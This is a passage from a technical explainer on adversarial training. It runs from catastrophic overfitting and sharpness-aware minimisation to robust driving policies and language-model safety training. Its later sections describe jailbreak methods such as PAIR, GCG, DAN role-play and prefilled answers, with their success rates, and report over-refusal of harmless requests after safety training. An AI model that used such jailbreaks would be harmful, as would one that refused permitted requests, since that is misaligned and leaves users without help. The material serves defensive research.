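The network trained on FGSM did better on attacked images than on unaltered ones, which is a clear sign of failure. The adversary uses the true label to compute its perturbation, so the network can learn to recognise the label from the perturbation. When ε is small, the loss is often close to linear within the ε-ball, so one step finds nearly the same perturbations as PGD.

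Researchers now call this failure catastrophic overfitting, and it happens suddenly, often after many epochs of normal progress. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) trained a ResNet-18 with FGSM and found that its accuracy under ten PGD steps fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch. Pan then repeated the training and saved the weights every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. Someone who monitored only the training loss and accuracy on unaltered images would have thought the run was going well.

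Weak attacks also fail to reveal the collapse. Accuracy under three small PGD steps rose to 86% while ten steps were defeating the network. The only early warning Pan found was a widening angle between the FGSM perturbation and a PGD perturbation. Its cosine, which is 1 when the two point the same way, fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before the collapse. That is less than one epoch, so a check at the end of each epoch can miss the drop.

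Pan's explanation is that the training loss barely changes when the network loses its robustness, so gradient descent does little to restore it. Along a straight line from a robust set of weights to a collapsed one, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level, but the network lost 69–77% of its accuracy under PGD. Images that the network had classified by a narrow margin became vulnerable first, and images became vulnerable in a similar order in a second network trained independently.

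*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the failure to a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular pattern in the input. In this view, the network overfits to the one-step perturbation, which acts as the trigger. This fits the 95.1% accuracy in the table. It is also compatible with Pan's account, which describes where the weights go rather than what the network has learned.

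Most remedies change how the one-step adversary works. *SORA* lists random starting points, step sizes that adapt during training, and extra penalties in the loss. N-FGSM, a popular method, starts from stronger noise and doesn't clip the result. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) credits these changes with preventing the collapse. The table shows Pan and Yao's results for some of these methods on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, averaged over three runs, each scored at its best checkpoint.

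| Method | Adversary | Unaltered images | AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | One step | 69.2% | 37.3% | 33 min |
| FGSM-RS | One step from a random start | 77.7% | 43.1% | 32 min |
| N-FGSM | One step from stronger noise | 78.6% | 47.8% | 32 min |
| GradAlign | One step, with a penalty on uneven gradients | 79.4% | 48.0% | 94 min |
| NuAT | One step, with a penalty on changed outputs | 81.0% | 50.1% | 49 min |
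| PGD | Several steps | 85.4% | 44.3% | 116 min |
| PGD, averaged weights | Several steps | 82.4% | 50.5% | 117 min |

Pan and Yao conclude that good one-step methods can match or surpass PGD. The comparison with plain PGD favors the one-step methods because they use averaged weights and plain PGD doesn't. Against PGD with averaged weights, NuAT is 0.4 points behind but takes 42% of the time, which is still a good tradeoff. Some fast methods remain unreliable. The standard deviation across three runs was 5 points for FGSM-RS and 25 for ELLE.

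Pan's remedy instead keeps a running average of the weights, in which the weights after each new batch count for 0.05%. The collapse took about 75 batches, so the collapsed weights make up less than 4% of the average, which stayed robust throughout. When accuracy under PGD on the validation images drops too far below its best value, the method replaces the current weights with the average and continues training. It allows up to five resets, at least three epochs apart.

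Pan combined this with a one-step method that penalises differences between the network's outputs on unaltered and attacked images. Half of its CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets, but none did with them. With resets, accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.5%, level with PGD and averaged weights. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it reached 27.2%, slightly above PGD with roughly half the computation. Resets aren't enough to stabilise plain FGSM training, because the averaged weights eventually drift too. They therefore need to be combined with a training method that keeps the averaged weights robust.

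### Slow decline late in training

PGD training rarely collapses, but it often shows robust overfitting, the slower decline that BETA reduced. Cevher's lecture gives figures for several training methods on CIFAR-10. MART is a variant of adversarial training that puts more emphasis on misclassified examples.

| Training | Unaltered images, best checkpoint | Unaltered images, last | PGD attack, best checkpoint | PGD attack, last |
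|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 82.0% | 75.4% | 42.6% | 1.5% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.7% | 83.2% | 46.7% | 39.9% |
| TRADES | 81.6% | 81.4% | 47.9% | 42.3% |
| MART | 78.8% | 77.2% | 49.1% | 41.1% |

The warning sign is a widening gap between accuracy on attacked training images, which keeps rising, and accuracy on attacked test images. Ordinary accuracy is not a useful warning because it hardly changes in the last three rows.

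Robey and colleagues link the decline to the surrogate loss that both players share. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) proposes a different cause. Early in training, a network uses features that several classes have in common, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. Later it relies instead on features specific to one class, and its robustness falls. The paper also found a sudden and almost complete loss of the shared features after catastrophic overfitting. These measurements show that the shared features and the robustness disappear together, but not that losing the features causes the decline.

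Keeping the best checkpoint avoids most of the damage, and averaging the weights can help further. In Pan and Yao's table, where both PGD rows use the best checkpoint, averaging raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 6.2 points but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 3 points. It added about 1% to training time. Some designers also perturb the weights during training so that small changes to the final weights do little harm.

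### The cost in ordinary accuracy

In the 2017 experiments, PGD training lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 95.2% to 87.3% for the larger network and from 92.7% to 79.4% for a smaller one. The extra capacity reduced the drop from 13.3 points to 7.9. Mądry and colleagues explain that a robust network needs a more complicated decision boundary because it has to correctly classify every point in a ball around each image, not just the image itself.

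The training method also affects the tradeoff between accuracy and robustness. On CIFAR-100, Pan and Yao found that the one-step method SSAT had 66.8% accuracy on unaltered images but only 18.8% under AutoAttack. GAT, another one-step method, was less accurate on unaltered images, at 65.5%, but more accurate under AutoAttack, at 22.1%.

Pan and Yao describe a fundamental tension between accuracy on unaltered images and accuracy under attack, but their figures also show that a method can fall short of the best available compromise. On CIFAR-10, GAT was 85.1% accurate on unaltered images and 49.2% accurate under AutoAttack. Plain PGD was almost equally accurate on unaltered images, at 85.4%, but nearly 5 points less accurate under AutoAttack. A designer should therefore compare methods on both measures before accepting a large drop in ordinary accuracy in exchange for robustness.

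### Harm when data are few

With a small training set, adversarial training can make a model less robust than ordinary training does. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2023), in *Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy*, proved this for a linear classifier with fewer training examples than input dimensions. In their data, the signal coordinate is r/2 for one class and −r/2 for the other, and the other coordinates are random noise. The adversary may move the signal coordinate by up to ε, which is too little to change its sign.

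With few examples, the classifier can also separate the training data using the noise. Let γ be the margin that the noise alone provides. The classifier that separates the attacked examples by the widest margin puts weight on the signal and the noise in the ratio

(r − 2ε) : 2γ

A larger training budget makes the signal look weaker, so the classifier relies more on noise, which is useless for new examples. When r = 12, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and γ is 4.5 (typical for 50 examples in 1,000 dimensions), ordinary training gives a ratio of 12 to 9. The resulting classifier errs on about 2.3% of new inputs under a test attack of 4.5. Training against the same attack lowers the ratio to 3 to 9. It also raises the error under attack to about 31% and the error on unaltered inputs from almost zero to 2.3%.

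Clarysse and colleagues found the same effect in neural networks. On a version of Waterbirds where the adversary changed the lighting on the bird, adversarial training with 20 images made the network's answers slightly less sensitive to lighting but increased its ordinary errors by much more. With enough images, adversarial training helped. The effect also appeared on CIFAR-10 when the adversary covered a small square of the image.

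These attacks are visible and remove information about the object, as shadows, motion blur and stickers do. A small change spread over all the pixels may barely alter the features that identify the class, so the result doesn't apply directly to the usual ℓ∞-bounded attacks. For attacks that hide part of the object, training at the budget expected in use is no longer a safe default. A designer with few examples should also try several smaller budgets, including zero, and compare the models under the same attack.

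## Perturbing the model's weights or the simulated environment

PGD training perturbs each image separately. An adversary can instead perturb parameters that all the examples share, either the network's weights or the settings of the simulator the model acts in, such as mass and friction. Training against changes to the weights is mainly meant to improve performance on new data of the same kind, while training against changes to the simulator is meant to prepare the model for a world that behaves differently.

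### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, let the adversary move the whole vector of weights, w, by a distance of up to ρ. The learner minimises the worst training loss within that distance:

min over w of max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε)

A narrow valley in the loss does badly by this standard, however low its floor, because a small move leads up its walls. The method, known as SAM, repeats four steps:

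1. Compute the gradient of the loss at w.
2. Move a distance ρ in the direction of that gradient, to w + ε.
3. Compute the gradient there.
4. Go back to w and take an ordinary descent step, using the gradient from step 3.

Suppose a model has a single weight w, and the loss is 9w² when w is negative and w² otherwise, so the loss is steeper to the left of zero than to the right. Let ρ be 0.4 and the learning rate 0.05, and suppose w starts at −0.1. The slope there is −1.8, so the loss increases to the left and the adversary moves w to −0.5, where the slope is −9. The learner uses that slope to update the weight from −0.1, moving it 0.45 to the right.

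| | w | Loss | Worst loss within 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −0.10 | 0.090 | 2.25 |
| After an ordinary step | −0.01 | 0.001 | 1.51 |
| After a SAM step | 0.35 | 0.123 | 0.56 |

The SAM step raises the loss at w itself but moves w farther from the steep wall. The lowest worst-case loss is 0.36, at w = 0.2, but SAM does not settle there. At any positive w, the loss increases to the right, so the adversary perturbs w to the right even when the left wall is higher. The weight therefore drifts left past 0.2 until it crosses zero, where the steep slope causes a large step back to the right.

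Each SAM update needs two gradients, so Foret and colleagues let ordinary training run for up to twice as many epochs and reported its best result. SAM still reduced the error of a WideResNet from 2.2% to 1.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 16.1% to 12.8% on CIFAR-100. On the much larger ImageNet dataset, it reduced the error of a ResNet-152 from 20.3% to 18.4%. For one heavily regularised network, CIFAR-100 error fell only from 10.6% to 10.3%. SAM helped most when the training labels were unreliable. With 40% of the CIFAR-10 training labels randomly changed, a small network trained with SAM reached 93.4% accuracy on correctly labelled test images, compared with 68.8% after ordinary training.

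### Does flatness explain the gains?

Step 4 is odd because it updates w using the gradient computed at w + ε. By Danskin's theorem, this would be correct if w + ε were the only worst point within distance ρ of w, but step 2 only approximates that point. The exact gradient of the loss at the approximate point includes a term for how ε changes with w. Foret and colleagues dropped this term to save computation, and in a first experiment, including it made the results worse.

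Chen and Zhou (2026) offer an explanation in *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization*. They plotted the loss around the weights during training and found that the gradient from step 3 points more directly toward the highest nearby loss than the gradient at w does. Stepping against it therefore moves the weights more directly away from that peak. They proved a version of this for a loss that is roughly quadratic and curves upward in every direction, provided the peak is far enough away.

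The plots also showed that the direction is often inaccurate, and that extra ascent steps can make it less accurate. A ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 reached 78.6% accuracy with ordinary training, 80.9% with one-step SAM and 80.7% with four-step SAM. Chen and Zhou then tried a better adversary, which measures the loss in several directions once per epoch and picks the direction with the highest loss. Training against it gave 81.3% accuracy with one ascent step and 81.4% with four. Most of the improvement over ordinary training therefore comes from the crude one-step adversary.

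It is less clear whether the improvement comes from flatter minima. Foret and colleagues found that the largest curvature of the loss at the end of training was about 24 without SAM and 1 with it. But curvature depends partly on how the weights are scaled. In a network with ReLU units, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 changes the curvature without changing any output.

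*A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) therefore included measures that such rescaling does not affect. It compared networks trained with and without SAM, weight decay and data augmentation. The regularised networks often ended in sharper minima and still did better on new data. Flatness was associated with a smaller gap between training and test performance among the unregularised networks, but not among those trained with both augmentation and SAM. *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* (2025) also cites studies that found little correlation between sharpness and performance on new data.

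SAM improves accuracy, whatever the reason. But the evidence weighs against using flatness to choose between networks trained in different ways, when they can be compared directly on a validation set.

### Attacking weights and images together

*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) adds a weight adversary to PGD training. The image adversary chooses a separate change for each image, while the weight adversary chooses one change, v, that raises the average loss over the whole batch. The size of v in each layer may be at most a fraction γ of the size of that layer's weights, so rescaling the layers doesn't alter the adversary's power. With the method's usual settings, each update goes as follows:

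1. Perturb the images with ten PGD steps.
2. Take one step up the loss on those images with respect to the weights, which gives v.
3. Compute the gradient at w + v on the same images.
4. Take a descent step with that gradient, then subtract v.

This adds only about 8% to the training time because ten-step PGD training already computes eleven gradients for each update. SAM also adds one gradient, but that doubles the work of ordinary training, which otherwise computes only one.

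The table gives the accuracy of WideResNets on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with a γ of 0.005. RST also trains on extra unlabelled images.

| Training | Unaltered images | Unaltered images, with weight adversary | AutoAttack | AutoAttack, with weight adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 86.1% | 85.6% | 52.6% | 54.0% |
| TRADES | 84.7% | 85.4% | 53.1% | 56.2% |
| MART | 84.2% | 84.4% | 51.1% | 54.2% |
| RST | 89.7% | 88.3% | 59.5% | 60.1% |

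The weight adversary also prevented most of the robust overfitting in a smaller network, raising its accuracy under PGD at the last checkpoint from 44.4% to 54.7%. Random changes to the weights did not work as a substitute, because they had to be more than a hundred times larger to flatten the loss, and at that size they also made the network harder to train.

Here too, a flatter loss does not always mean higher test robustness. Among the methods the paper compared, stopping PGD training early gave the flattest loss and the smallest gap between training and test robustness, but not the highest test robustness, because the network was not yet very robust even on its training images.

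### Attacking a language model's activations

Activations are the numbers a network computes in its intermediate layers as it processes an input. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) perturb activations to protect language models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer harmful requests it was trained to refuse. They reason that fine-tuning tends to suppress a harmful ability without removing it. An adversary that changes activations can try to restore the ability without having to find a prompt that does. It can also use ordinary gradient steps, which don't work directly on text.

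Each training example consists of a harmful request, a refusal and a harmful answer. The adversary adds a vector of limited length to the activations for the request, usually in four evenly spaced layers, and uses PGD to make the harmful answer more likely. The learner then adjusts the weights so that the model refuses despite the added vectors. It also trains on harmless conversations to keep the model useful. The adversary can instead make the refusal less likely, without aiming for any particular answer. This untargeted version worked about as well against some jailbreaks and much worse against others.

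*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses one payoff for both players, the loss on the refusal minus the loss on the harmful answer. The learner lowers it and the adversary raises it, so the game is zero-sum. In this paper's version, the adversary takes 16 gradient steps and each added vector has a length below 6.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model, before and after two kinds of training. One was plain refusal training, and the other added attacks on both the activations and the embeddings, the vectors that represent the input text. The table shows how often each jailbreak succeeded.

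| Jailbreak | Original model | Refusal training | With the added attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another language model rewrites the request (PAIR) | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| The attacker writes the start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| A gradient-guided search finds a suffix (GCG) | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples of compliance, plus GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

The added attacks lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 63.9% to 61.3%, and took nine times as much computation as refusal training. The table doesn't separate the effects of the activation and embedding attacks. On Llama 2, however, training with both gave better average robustness than embedding attacks alone, with the same amount of computation. Training with both also took less than 1/700 as many passes through the network as R2D2, a defence that trains on jailbreak suffixes found by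 searching through actual text.

An adversary that always aims for the same harmful answer may prepare a model for only one kind of failure. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses an adversary with no target answer. This adversary learns a set of directions to add at an early layer. Each direction shifts the activations at a later layer, and its shift is averaged over many harmful requests. The adversary maximises the nuclear norm of these average shifts, which is large when they are long and point in different directions. For example, two shifts of length 1 have a nuclear norm of 2 if they are at right angles but only about 1.41 if they are identical.

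The resulting directions brought out different behaviours, including role-play, computer code and answers in other languages. On the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B, the average harmfulness score under GCG was 49.9 out of 100 before training, 6.9 after targeted training and 1.3 after training with the new adversary. The gap between the two training methods was larger for a jailbreak that hides the request in code, where the scores were 23.3, 19.9 and 6.3. Training on the 64 most dissimilar directions worked as well as training on all 512, which suggests that variety matters more than number.

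### An adversary inside a simulator

The designer controls the model's weights but not real-world conditions such as the friction of a floor. Robust adversarial reinforcement learning (Pinto et al.) trains a robot against an adversary that pushes it. Each has a policy, a rule that chooses an action based on the robot's current state. The adversary's reward is the negative of the robot's. Both learn by trial and error because the designer usually can't compute a gradient through the simulator.

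Pinto and colleagues then tested the robots under conditions not seen in training, including a heavier or lighter torso and more or less friction. Robots trained against the adversary generally kept more of their reward than robots trained without one. The adversary had only pushed the robots, so learning to withstand pushes also helped them handle changes in mass and friction. But the tests took place in the same simulator, so they don't show how the robots would handle physical effects that it leaves out.

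### A policy player against a dynamics player

Alternating between two neural networks in this way comes with no guarantee. Guha and Lee (2023), in *Solving Robust MDPs through No-Regret Dynamics*, prove one for a simpler setting. A Markov decision process (MDP) describes a task by its states, the available actions, the rewards and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. In a robust MDP, those transition probabilities may be anything in a given set, and the aim is a policy with the highest worst-case total reward. Future rewards count for less, by a factor γ per step. (This γ has nothing to do with the limit on weight changes.)

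In each round, the policy player chooses a policy with the perturbed-leader rule of Suggala and Netrapalli. The dynamics player sees this policy and responds with the transition probabilities that make it do worst. Both need an optimisation oracle, and Guha and Lee use projected gradient steps for this. After T rounds with S gradient steps per oracle call, the expected shortfall from the best worst-case reward is of order

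1/√T + 1/√S

Ignoring constants, bringing each term down to 0.05 takes 400 rounds with 400 gradient steps per player, or 320,000 steps in all.

Gradient steps can serve as an oracle here because of a property called gradient dominance, which means that the slope is steep at any choice much worse than the best one. The search therefore can't get stuck at a poor choice. Guha and Lee prove that the property holds when the policy and the transition probabilities are both tables, with the policy table giving a separate probability for every action in every state. The property may not hold when a neural network computes the policy.

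Even with tables, the constants can be very large. One of them is 1/(1 − γ) times the largest ratio between how often the best policy visits a state and how often a run starts there. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the best policy spends 10% of its time in a state where only 0.1% of runs start. The constant is then at least 10,000. The number of gradient steps needed grows with the square of this constant, so it is at least 100 million times higher than with a constant of 1.

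The analysis also assumes that the players know the expected reward of each policy exactly, when in practice they would have to estimate it from trial runs. Its guarantee applies to the series of policies as a whole, not to any single policy, so a user would have to draw a policy at random at the start of each run. This brings back the problem of deploying a mixture.

### Generating dangerous traffic

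Events such as aggressive cut-ins are rare in recorded driving data. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) presents ADV-0, in which an adversary controls other traffic around the car being trained. Many earlier adversaries aimed only to cause collisions, but this one tries to lower the car's total reward, which also covers progress and comfort. It can therefore succeed by making the car stall at a junction or leave the road.

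Limiting how far the adversary can depart from normal traffic keeps its behaviour plausible. Under this limit, the best adversary multiplies the normal probability of each manoeuvre by exp(−R/τ), where R is the car's reward and τ is a setting called the temperature, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose another driver normally stays in lane 99% of the time, giving the car a reward of 50, and cuts in 1% of the time, giving it 0. The adversary cuts in 60% of the time at a temperature of 10, but only 3% of the time at a temperature of 50.

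Each round of training goes as follows:

1. A model trained on normal traffic generates candidate paths for another vehicle.
2. A quick geometric calculation estimates the car's reward for each path, using the car's own recent paths.
3. The adversary draws a path, favouring those with low estimated rewards.
4. The generating model learns from pairs of candidates to prefer the more damaging one.
5. The car's policy trains in the resulting traffic.

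The estimates in step 2 avoid the need to run a full simulation of every candidate. They ranked pairs of candidates correctly 80% of the time. The car's average reward was 29.9 under attacks selected using the estimates, compared with 27.6 under attacks selected using full simulation.

The paper proves that an idealised version of this process converges to a unique Nash equilibrium. The proof assumes that each player optimises exactly, which neural networks trained on estimated rewards don't do. A second theorem bounds from below the car's reward in real traffic. The bound is its reward against the adversary minus a penalty:

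√2 × γ/(1 − γ) × V × √D

V is the highest possible value of the reward, and D measures how far the adversary's traffic departs from normal traffic. If γ is 0.99, a common choice, the penalty is 140 × V × √D. This is larger than V unless D is below about 0.00005, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee against an adversary that changes the traffic noticeably.

The evidence therefore comes from tests in a driving simulator, using scenarios from recorded traffic. The table gives averages over six learning algorithms, and the last two columns also average over recorded traffic and four kinds of attack. CAT is an earlier method that trains on likely collisions.

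| Training | Crashes in recorded traffic | Crashes under ADV-0's attacks | Crashes, average | Route completed, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic | 20.9% | 37.4% | 32.0% | 64.4% |
| Heuristic attacks | 20.1% | 33.1% | 28.7% | 65.0% |
| CAT | 18.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% | 67.6% |
| ADV-0 without step 4 | 16.7% | 31.7% | 25.8% | 68.3% |
| ADV-0 | 15.9% | 28.9% | 24.0% | 71.0% |

The full ADV-0 method did best even against attacks from other methods. Under CAT's attacks, cars trained with ADV-0 crashed 27.1% of the time, compared with 31.3% for cars trained on those attacks. The ADV-0 cars are still far from safe, since they crashed in 16% of ordinary recorded scenarios.

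The paper also tested the cars on dangerous scenarios selected from real driving logs and replayed in the simulator. When the surrounding traffic could react, cars trained with ADV-0 had near misses in 63% of scenarios, compared with 83% for CAT and 90% for training on recorded traffic. But when the surrounding traffic could not react, training on heuristic attacks gave a slightly longer average minimum time to collision than ADV-0 did, 1.60 seconds compared with 1.53.

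### Signs that the adversary is too strong

The clearest sign that the adversary is too strong is that the learner does badly even on its training task. Raising the weight adversary's limit γ from 0.005 to 0.02 made the loss flatter still, but reduced robustness on both training and test images. This differs from overfitting, in which training performance stays high. Pinto and colleagues' robots also failed at their training task when the adversary could push too hard.

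In the driving work, a moderate temperature of 0.1 gave the best results. A very low temperature made the adversary choose the most damaging candidate every time, and results were worse, probably because the attacks overwhelmed the car early in training. A temperature of 5 was also worse, because the attacks became almost random.

Excessive caution is harder to notice because it improves the safety figures. A car that never moves causes no crashes, so a designer should check crashes and progress together. On average, cars trained with ADV-0 crashed less and completed more of their routes. Fine-tuning two existing motion planners with ADV-0 reduced crashes by about a quarter and increased route completion, but the paper also reports some loss of efficiency.

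In language models, excessive caution shows up as refusals of harmless requests. Chen, Wang and colleagues tested this with requests that sound harmful but aren't. Llama-3-8B refused 10.0% of them before training, 38.4% after training against targeted activation attacks and 19.5% after training with their own method. They didn't vary the strength of the attacks, so the increase may have other causes, such as too few harmless examples in training. Sheshadri and colleagues saw almost no such effect in their own version of the model, which complied with 99.8% of harmless requests written in the style of harmful ones. The two groups used different training data and tests, but the contrast suggests that checks for over-refusal should include borderline requests.

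## Training against an opponent that also learns

Users can't change a language model's activations, so an adversary that writes prompts is more realistic than one that changes activations. A language model can learn to write these prompts. Because both players then learn, researchers usually call the adversary the attacker and the learner the defender. The defender has to answer the attacker's prompts safely without refusing ordinary requests.

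### One model in both roles

Developers usually fix safety failures in alternating rounds. Red-teamers, who are people or programs that search for failures, attack a finished model, and the developers retrain it on the attacks that worked. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, object that each side then overfits to an outdated opponent. Their method, Self-RedTeam, trains attack and defence together at every step. A single language model plays both roles under different instructions:

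1. The attacker receives a seed, a plain request that is either harmful or harmless.
2. It rewrites the seed so that a harmful request looks innocent or a harmless one looks suspicious.
3. The defender sees only the rewritten prompt and answers it.
4. A separate judge model decides whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal.
5. Both roles receive rewards, and reinforcement learning updates the shared weights.

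Both roles write out their reasoning before they act, and neither sees the other's. Half the seeds go to the defender unchanged, so it also trains on plain requests.

The game reward has one part for harm and one for refusal. The table shows the defender's reward if each part is worth one point. The attacker receives the negative of the defender's total.

| Prompt | Answer | Harm part | Refusal part | Total |
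|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +1 | +1 | 2 |
| Harmful | Safe, but not a refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Harmless | Helpful and safe | +1 | +1 | 2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmless | Harmful | −1 | +1 | 0 |

With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, a defender that refuses everything averages 1 point, half the maximum. If the reward had no refusal part, that defender would earn the maximum. The attacker also earns a reward for preserving the seed's intent, and both roles earn a reward for using the required format.

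The update makes outputs with above-average rewards more likely and penalises drift from the original model. Liu and colleagues found it important to compute the average separately for each role. Suppose nine attacks out of ten fail and score −2, while the tenth scores 0. The defender's scores are then nine 2s and a 0, so the average over both roles is 0 and the best attack scores no better than average. The attacker's own average is −1.8, so computing it separately lets the update reinforce that attack.

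### What an equilibrium would guarantee

Liu and colleagues prove that if the two players are at a Nash equilibrium, the defender answers every prompt safely. In the theorem, an unsafe answer scores −1 and a safe one scores between 0 and 1. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose the defender answers some prompt unsafely.
2. The attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the defender's average reward to −1. At equilibrium the attacker can't improve on its current choice, so the average must already be −1.
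3. The defender could refuse everything and average at least 0. It would gain by switching, so the players were not at an equilibrium.

The proof needs several things to be true:

- **Refusal is always available and never scores below zero.** Step 3 depends on this.
- **The judge gives −1 to every unsafe answer.** "Safe" means safe according to the judge. With the equal parts in the table, a harmful answer to a harmless prompt scores 0, so the harm part would have to be worth more than the refusal part.
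- **The attacker can send any prompt.** Liu and colleagues treat the rewards for format and intent as approximate limits on what the players may do. The guarantee then covers only attackers within those limits.
- **Each player can change its choice alone.** When one set of weights plays both roles, changing the attacker also changes the defender.
- **The defender always gives the same answer to the same prompt.** Language models usually sample their answers.

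The last condition matters because, without it, a defender can give unsafe answers at a Nash equilibrium. Suppose the best possible answer to prompt A is a refusal, which scores 0, and the defender gives it. On prompt B, the defender is helpful half the time, for a score of 1, and unsafe half the time, for −1. If the attacker always sends A, it can't gain by switching to B, because B also averages 0. The defender can't gain by changing its answers either, because its answer to A is already the best possible and B never comes up. The two strategies are therefore a Nash equilibrium.

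*MAGIC*, which trains separate attacker and defender models, points out that the Nash theorem guarantees safety only in expectation. It uses a stricter concept, subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the defender responds optimally to every prompt, including prompts the attacker never sends. Every answer the defender might give then scores at least as well as a refusal, whatever the attacker does. In practice, the attacker is used to find prompts on which the defender is not yet optimal.

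Training does not reach either equilibrium. Liu and colleagues state that their theorem does not guarantee convergence, and *MAGIC* calls an exact equilibrium generally intractable for large language models. Late in Self-RedTeam's training, the defender answered nearly all of its own attacker's prompts harmlessly. But the trained version of Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model, failed on 37% of the adversarial prompts in WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests. At a true equilibrium, the attacker would have used such prompts.

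### What self-play adds to fixed attacks

Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-14B against a fixed set of prompts. Some runs included ordinary fine-tuning on 30,000 of the original model's answers to preserve conversational ability. DAN is a collection of jailbreaks in which the user asks the model to play an unrestricted character. AlpacaEval compares a model's answers with those of a reference model.

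| Training | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | Harmful answers, DAN | Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 21.7% | 99.2% | 36.9% |
| Fixed prompts and fine-tuning | 50.5% | 10.4% | 98.8% | 35.5% |
| Self-play and fine-tuning | 37.2% | 10.6% | 96.9% | 38.1% |
| Self-play alone | 27.2% | 4.0% | 95.5% | 21.0% |

Training against a learning attacker helped on WildJailbreak but not on DAN. Self-play alone produced the safest model, but its answers to ordinary requests became much worse. Without the fine-tuning, self-play took 44–48% longer than training on fixed prompts, because the attacker had to write new prompts.

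The trained models also resisted attacks that adapt to the model better. The attack success rate against Qwen2.5-14B fell from 21.8% to 10.8% under PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting the request. It fell only from 76% to 66% under X-Teaming, which plans attacks over several turns of conversation.

### Dropping the zero-sum payoff

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) argues that the attacker and defender do not have exactly opposite aims. The defender should help with harmless requests and respond to harmful ones with safe, related information, so it fails at both if it produces gibberish. If the attacker's payoff were the negative of the defender's, the attacker could win by making the defender produce gibberish, which would teach the defender little about deception.

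How far this objection applies to Self-RedTeam depends on how its judge labels gibberish. If the judge labels it as neither harmful nor a refusal, the defender loses two points by answering a harmful prompt with gibberish but none by answering a harmless prompt that way.

In their method, AdvGame, the attacker tries to make the defender misjudge whether a prompt is harmful. It wins if the defender responds helpfully on a harmful seed or evasively on a harmless one. Gibberish is a poor result for both players. Robey and colleagues also gave the two players different objectives, but did so because a surrogate loss can mislead the adversary.

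AdvGame also uses separate weights for the two players. Paulus and colleagues argue that a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted to do so is necessarily unsafe as a defender. Each round works as follows:

1. The attacker writes two versions of a seed, and a judge rejects any that change its meaning.
2. The defender writes two answers to each remaining version.
3. The judge picks the better answer in each pair, by safety for harmful seeds and by helpfulness for harmless ones.
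4. The judge compares the winning answers to the two versions by the attacker's standard, which determines the better attack.
5. Both models learn from their pairs of winners and losers.

The judge compares outputs because language models are better at choosing between two answers than at giving consistent scores. For each pair, the loss is

−log σ(β log(w / l))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The ratio w is the winner's current probability divided by its probability under the original model, and l is the same ratio for the loser. With β = 0.1, the loss starts at 0.69. If training doubles the winner's probability and halves the loser's, the loss falls to 0.63.

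Paulus and colleagues show that an idealised version of this game has a unique equilibrium, because both players are penalised for moving away from their original models. But the same penalty keeps the equilibrium from being perfectly safe. The optimal defender multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales. With β = 0.1, a reward advantage of 1 multiplies the odds of a safe answer over an unsafe one by about 22,000, but the unsafe answer's probability never reaches zero.

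### Comparing the two methods

Paulus and colleagues tested both methods on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using GPT-4o as the judge for most of the safety tests. GCG, the gradient-guided search for a suffix, usually produces unreadable text. Lower is better in the first five rows, which show how often attacks succeeded, and higher is better in the last three.

| Test | Qwen, original | Qwen, Self-RedTeam | Qwen, AdvGame | Llama, original | Llama, Self-RedTeam | Llama, AdvGame |
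|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, stored jailbreaks | 31.6% | 16.8% | 4.7% | 25.0% | 14.9% | 7.4% |
| WildJailbreak | 69.6% | 41.1% | 8.5% | 58.6% | 11.5% | 6.4% |
| DAN | 36.3% | 36.3% | 10.3% | 49.3% | 32.3% | 42.0% |
| PAIR | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% | 42.5% | 23.7% | 9.1% |
| GCG | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% | 42.8% | 25.3% | 24.4% |
| Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak | 100.0% | 98.4% | 94.4% | 98.8% | 72.8% | 69.9% |
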